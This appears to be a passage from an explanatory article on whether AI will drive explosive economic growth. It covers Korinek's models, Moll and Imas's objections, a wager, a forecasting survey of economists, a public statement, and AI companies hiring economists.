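Korinek's own account allows for bottlenecks. His Bank of England slides list several reasons for people to keep some work after AGI. He treats slow adoption, unwritten know-how and legal restrictions as temporary, and human connection, religion and the oversight of AI as more fundamental. In his take-off sequence, AI first devalues cognitive work, self-replicating robots follow "soon" afterwards, and rapid economic growth comes last. Under that sequence, several years of highly capable AI with ordinary growth would not be surprising.

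### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas concede more than Jones does, writing in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely". They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast.

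The people Moll and Imas name as targets are mostly from AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but the phrase could also mean two or three doublings over the decade, which is 15–23% a year.

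They recommend thinking about people's future wealth before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be extraordinary for a rich country. An economy growing by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

Moll and Imas have no quarrel with the theory. They point out that an ordinary textbook growth model produces an explosion if one plugs in harmless-looking numbers. In their view, though, five assumptions all have to hold in practice. Korinek's models had appeared before their essay and are not answers to it, but most of the assumptions apply to them too:

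1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy. Korinek and Suh choose the speed of automation as an input, and Trammell and Korinek's most dramatic results require machines that can do everything.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If they spend their gains on personal services, or on goods that need scarce materials, those things limit growth. Trammell and Korinek's simplest model has only one good, so spending cannot shift in this way. Their version with scarce resources keeps the resource share at 5%.
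3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it. In Trammell and Korinek's models all saving turns into machines, which rules out a shortage of demand. Korinek's slides do consider a shortfall caused by job losses, and recommend that governments respond with fiscal policy.
4. Cyber incidents involving AI do not destroy much economic value. Korinek's growth equations leave this out. Jones has a related worry, that weak links delay the benefits of AI but make its harms quicker, since an attack on one essential system can be very costly.
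5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively. Davidson and colleagues study the conditions for this.

In some of Korinek's work, double-digit growth does not require the fifth assumption, because machines that build machines can produce that growth without new inventions.

Recent evidence on automated AI research is mixed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, modelled AI research as a set of tasks that hold one another back. He found that AI progress can keep accelerating without more computers or researchers only if two things improve fast enough: the share of research tasks AI can do, and the amount of research it gets from each unit of computing power. The rate of return for each must exceed one. He estimates 3.45 for the first and 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52) for the second,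 and the acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. His model covers AI progress, not GDP, and leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

Requiring several assumptions at once does lower the odds. Five independent conditions, each with a 60% chance of holding, would all hold only about 8% of the time. But these five are unlikely to be independent, because AI that automated research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere.

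### The bet

Moll has also put money on his view. In August 2026, he and Andrew Ho made a bet with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Imas and Korinek are not part of the bet. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession does not count. The population count includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

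MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's side. At these 4:1 odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if they put the chance of explosive growth above 20%, and Moll's side if they put it below. Taking the bet therefore didn't require MacAskill's side to believe that explosive growth was likely, or Moll's side to believe that it was extremely unlikely.

Moll could also win the bet even if his essay turned out to be wrong, as it would if growth reached 12% in 2032. He might win even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Its 15.4% is growth in total GDP, and if the population grew by half a percent, GDP per person would rise by about 14.8%.

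### Looking for AI in the statistics

AI has improved rapidly for several years, but overall growth has not taken off. Korinek accepts this, and in the video that accompanies Cole's profile he suggested that companies are still working out how to use AI and that the productivity of cognitive work is hard to measure.

Investment in AI is much easier to see. In the International Monetary Fund article *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, Estevao (2026) reported that US investment in information-processing equipment and software rose by 16.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and that GDP would have been much weaker without AI. But building data centres raises GDP whether or not the AI they run makes anyone else more productive.

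The lack of a wider effect is weak evidence against a later take-off. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data because businesses first had to reorganise around them. This defence gets weaker with time, especially for scenarios with very high growth by 2030.

Korinek and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada have meanwhile tried to measure AI separately. Their *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) treats AI as an economy of its own. According to Korinek's slides, the AI economy includes everything AI produces, while the "human economy" produces everything else and supplies AI with inputs such as chips and energy. Their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026) puts the AI economy at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of US GDP.

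The AI economy's growth rate depends on what is counted. According to the abstract of *Measuring the AI Economy*, spending on computing power for AI grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, and the amount of computing power by over 200%. The figure Korinek gave Cole, more than 2,000% a year, is for quality-adjusted AI output. In the Peterson Institute's version of the paper by Korinek and McKelvey, the figure for quality-adjusted AI GDP is more than 2,500%.

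If the lower figures are right, spending rose 2.4-fold each year, computing power threefold and quality-adjusted output 21-fold. Each year, a dollar therefore bought about 25% more computing power, and a unit of computing power yielded about seven times as much AI output. Most of the 2,000% comes from the quality adjustment, which uses the falling price of a given level of AI performance and estimates of progress in algorithms. If a company can buy last year's performance for a seventh of the price, the same spending counts as seven times the output. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) notes that the spending itself, $250 billion, consists of market purchases and is clearly part of GDP.

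Rapid growth in a small sector is not good evidence of a coming take-off. Computing power became vastly cheaper after 1970 while the US economy kept growing by about 2% a year, and Jones and Tonetti would expect overall growth to stay similarly steady when any other input improves much faster than the rest.

The rise in spending is more informative. Spending on AI more than doubled each year as prices fell, whereas it should have declined if the economy could use only a limited amount of AI. That somewhat favours Korinek, but much of the money pays for research and training that investors hope will bring in revenue later. Spending also can't keep growing this fast for long. At 140% a year, it would rise from $250 billion in 2025 to about $8 trillion in 2029, roughly a quarter of the present US economy.

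A stronger sign would be a change in what the AI economy has to buy from the human economy. It now depends on chip factories, power stations and construction crews, which all expand at an ordinary industrial pace. In Trammell and Korinek's model of machines that build machines, growth takes off because machines can supply these things themselves.

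## What economists expect, and what EconTAI has changed

Acemoglu, Jones, Moll and Imas are only a few prominent economists. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed a wider group for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026): 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. The median economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s.

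Respondents took part between October 2025 and February 2026. They spent eight hours on the survey on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. They gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days.
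- In the rapid scenario, AI and robots outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

AI counts as able to do a task only if it does the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth.

| | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth 2025–29 | Growth 2045–49 | 2025–29 if progress is rapid | 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
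|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists are more optimistic than most official forecasters. Karger and colleagues compared nine government and private growth forecasts for the late 2020s, and eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, about half a point below the economists' forecast. If AI accounts for most of that gap, the economists expect several times as much growth from it as Acemoglu does.

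The forecasts for the late 2040s are a better test of whether economists expect explosive growth than those for 2025–29, because the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, after the earlier period ends. By the late 2040s, AI in that scenario would have outperformed people at most tasks for about fifteen years, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges for the rapid scenario, they found only a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4%.

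Trammell and Korinek's most dramatic results require machines that can do all work, whereas in the rapid scenario they can do only "most" of it. An economist who believes in Jones and Tonetti's weak links could therefore accept those results and still forecast 3.5% growth. In their written explanations, economists gave other reasons to expect slower growth, including the decades that electrification took to raise productivity, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey.

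The same economists expect rapid progress to change who earns income far more than it changes growth. In that scenario, labour's share of income falls from about 55% to 45% by 2050. The share of adults who work or look for work falls from 62.6% to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that drop to AI.

The sample is small and unusual. Of the 69 economists, 43 study growth and technology and 24 study AI. Only two came from the pool of well-known economists, which included the Nobel laureates. Participants were younger than the economists on the invitation list, more often European and less often published in top journals. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers for experience and region, which made little difference. They suspect that the charts of past growth in the survey pulled forecasts towards historical rates.

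### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

In October 2025, Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, which tests AI models' abilities, collected forecasts of AI's economic effects and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, people who expect explosive growth and people who don't would make similar forecasts if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. That fits Acemoglu and Korinek fairly well, since both think very large gains depend on something close to AGI.

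Karger and colleagues tested the claim by separating the sources of variation in the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030. About 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from economists expecting different growth under the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely each scenario was. The results for 2050 are similar, so these economists disagree mostly about economics.

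The 0.3% is small partly because the economists think AI progress has little effect on growth. A quarter of them give the rapid scenario a chance of at least 20%, and another quarter give it less than 7%. But rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to their median growth forecast, so raising the scenario's probability from 7% to 20% raises expected growth by about 0.13 points. If they expected 18% growth in that scenario, as in some of Korinek's work, the same change in probability would raise expected growth by about two points.

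Comparisons between groups are also evidence against Cunningham's view. The economists and the AI experts assign almost the same probability to moderate or rapid progress, but their growth forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid progress differ by 1.8 percentage points. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than this survey's respondents did, but made much the same economic forecasts.

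The survey is a weaker test of Cunningham's claim about people who expect explosive growth, because few of them seem to have taken part. Even the AI experts' median of 5.3% is far below what some AI company leaders predict. The rapid scenario also sets no upper limit on what AI can do, so one respondent might imagine AI that barely qualifies and another AI that can do everything. The calculation would then count the difference between their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because respondents' explanations suggest that most of them pictured similar technology.

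No survey of expectations can show who is right, because nobody has seen an economy with such machines and the dispute is about whether past growth is still a good guide. The survey also can't show whether EconTAI has changed economists' minds, because it has no earlier round for comparison and began only two months after the initiative's launch. It will be more useful in 2030, when anyone can check the forecasts against what happened.

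### Research that assumes transformative AI

Korinek, EconTAI's founder, has had more visible success in changing what economists study. In 2025 he, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto published a research agenda for the economics of transformative AI. It covers growth and income distribution, as well as subjects that growth models usually leave out, such as who holds decision-making power and how people would find meaning with less work.

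Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek then edited a volume for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), based on a conference at Stanford in September 2025. They write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they asked participants to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI exists and work out what it would mean for their own field. Their example was Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of AI systems that match the brightest people in nearly every field and work 10 to 100 times faster.

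Sixteen papers came out of this, and not all of them point towards explosive growth. Ben Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 chapter on bottlenecks with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Pascual Restrepo finds that wages could fall to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income could approach zero. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet warn that AI could weaken the incentive to produce original information.

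The volume shows that well-known economists now consider the question worth their time, which is a real change for a subject that had few researchers when Korinek took it up. But contributors didn't have to believe that such AI is coming, so the volume isn't evidence that they expect explosive growth, and the survey suggests that most economists don't.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Korinek, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Cunningham released a public statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Paul Krugman, Acemoglu and the libertarian economist Tyler Cowen all signed.

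The statement, three short paragraphs long, warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentions large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. It ends by calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study transformative AI and to "steer" the technology so that it complements people.

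If the transformation meant a tenfold rise in income within 30 years, growth would have to average 8% a year. But the statement gives no growth rate, and its signatories don't commit to a probability by agreeing that something "may" or "could" happen, so someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of such a change could sign it honestly.

Acemoglu had already written in 2024 that nobody could completely rule out a rapid transformation, so he conceded nothing new about growth by signing. He said he couldn't have signed the first version and had helped revise it. He agreed most with the ending, because he thinks the industry's pursuit of AGI amounts to a plan to push people out of meaningful work. Recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption, but he still disagrees with Brynjolfsson about productivity. In August he told Fortune (2026) that they nevertheless "agree on many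 things".

The writer Noah Smith explained on his blog, Noahpinion, that he declined to sign because the statement names no policies and he expected people to associate him with whatever the organisers proposed later. He also objected to "steering", because inventors can't predict whether a technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists shortly before demand for them boomed. Smith added that employment rates for young and prime-age workers were about the same as before ChatGPT, so doing nothing might be the better policy. He said he would consider signing a more specific version.

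Smith's refusal to sign had little to do with growth. He even criticises the low productivity estimate by Acemoglu, who did sign, for arbitrarily leaving out parts of its own model. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution also objected mainly to policymakers steering a technology they don't yet understand.

Andrew McAfee, a long-time co-author of Brynjolfsson, addressed the growth dispute more directly. In Geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he agreed that AI would transform the economy but did not believe it would do so in an unprecedented way by 2030. He published an edited version of the letter that kept its call for research but replaced its call for steering with one for preparing to respond quickly.

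In *We are driving in the fog*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrongly attributed the title quotation, which came from the launch, to Korinek. Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes it to Cunningham. Korinek's comment was that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

### How much of this is EconTAI's doing

Little of this work can clearly be credited to EconTAI. The research agenda dates from August 2025, the month EconTAI launched, and Korinek's Wikipedia biography lists it as a working paper of UVA and the Stanford lab. The conference took place a month later, so its organisers had almost certainly begun planning it before EconTAI existed. The conference was part of an NBER programme with funding from the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft, and it followed a 2019 NBER volume on AI.

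EconTAI's part in the public statement is also hard to find. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, credited the statement to Stanford's lab. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic by then. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, traces some of the statement's ideas to a December 2025 conference at UVA's business school, but a UVA institute other than EconTAI hosted the conference. EconTAI appears neither in that article nor in Stanford's release.

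EconTAI's two directors, Korinek and Lockwood, wrote the NBER volume's paper on public finance, which covers how governments could raise money once taxes on wages no longer bring in much. Halperin, who is also at EconTAI, is one of the forecasting survey's fifteen authors. Both are solid research, though the economists might well have done this work without EconTAI.

Evidence from journals and teaching mostly concerns Korinek's work from before EconTAI's launch. The biography lists his survey with Trammell in the *Annual Review of Economics*, but the first draft came out in 2023. UVA Darden (2025) announced his new course on the economics of AI in June 2025, two months before the launch.

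Central banks are paying attention too. In a survey published as a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger and colleagues report that scenario-based policy plans by Korinek (2024) and Anthropic (2025) motivated some of their questions. The plans thus directly influenced research at a central bank, although Korinek's again predates EconTAI. Trammell is also a co-author of the survey, so it is not a fully independent sign of interest. After EconTAI's launch, Korinek gave a keynote at the Bank of England and worked with McKelvey of the Bank of Canada. The Federal Reserve's growth forecast does not yet reflect any of this, and was among those near 2% in the survey's comparison.

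Most of the economists who take transformative AI most seriously work outside universities, according to The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (2026). "AI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AI will change everything.

### Economists who work for AI companies

By July 2026 Anthropic had hired Korinek and Charles Jones, and Google had hired Imas. All three are on leave from their universities, according to Tiku's Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026). The companies offer better pay, large amounts of computing power and data that outsiders can't get. In return they get researchers whom the public and governments still see as partly independent.

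The most obvious danger is that a company blocks research it dislikes. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish. He didn't name the companies, so nobody can check the claim. Carson chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs.

Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what its economists could publish. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relied on reporting by WIRED.

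Companies can also influence economics without blocking anything. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Tiku that the prospect of a job at an AI company can narrow what researchers study and recommend. Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026) relays a similar argument that, because academics have limited time, funding for AI research can draw attention away from other questions without censorship.

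Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time, said that AI companies sometimes concentrate on a future in which automation takes every worker's job, and then pay less attention to other effects, such as worse jobs or companies using AI as a reason to reorganise their staff. Her concern applies directly to explosive growth scenarios.

The companies reply that their research helps the world prepare. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, said the institute aims to "produce better data for the world" even when the results reflect badly on AI. A Google spokesperson said society needs more research and data. Anthropic added that Jones serves as an independent expert on a Federal Reserve task force on AI. In these replies, the companies explain why the research is useful but not who decides whether to publish unwelcome results.

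According to UVA Darden, Korinek took no pay when he joined Anthropic's advisory council in 2025, to protect his independence as a researcher. He now works for the company, so that safeguard no longer applies.

The hiring does not seem to favor one view on growth. Imas co-wrote the case against double-digit growth, and Jones is best known in this debate for his work on bottlenecks. Korinek's main growth models predate his job at Anthropic, and other economists can check the equations. Outsiders have a harder time checking results that depend on a company's private data, or finding out which studies it chose not to publish.
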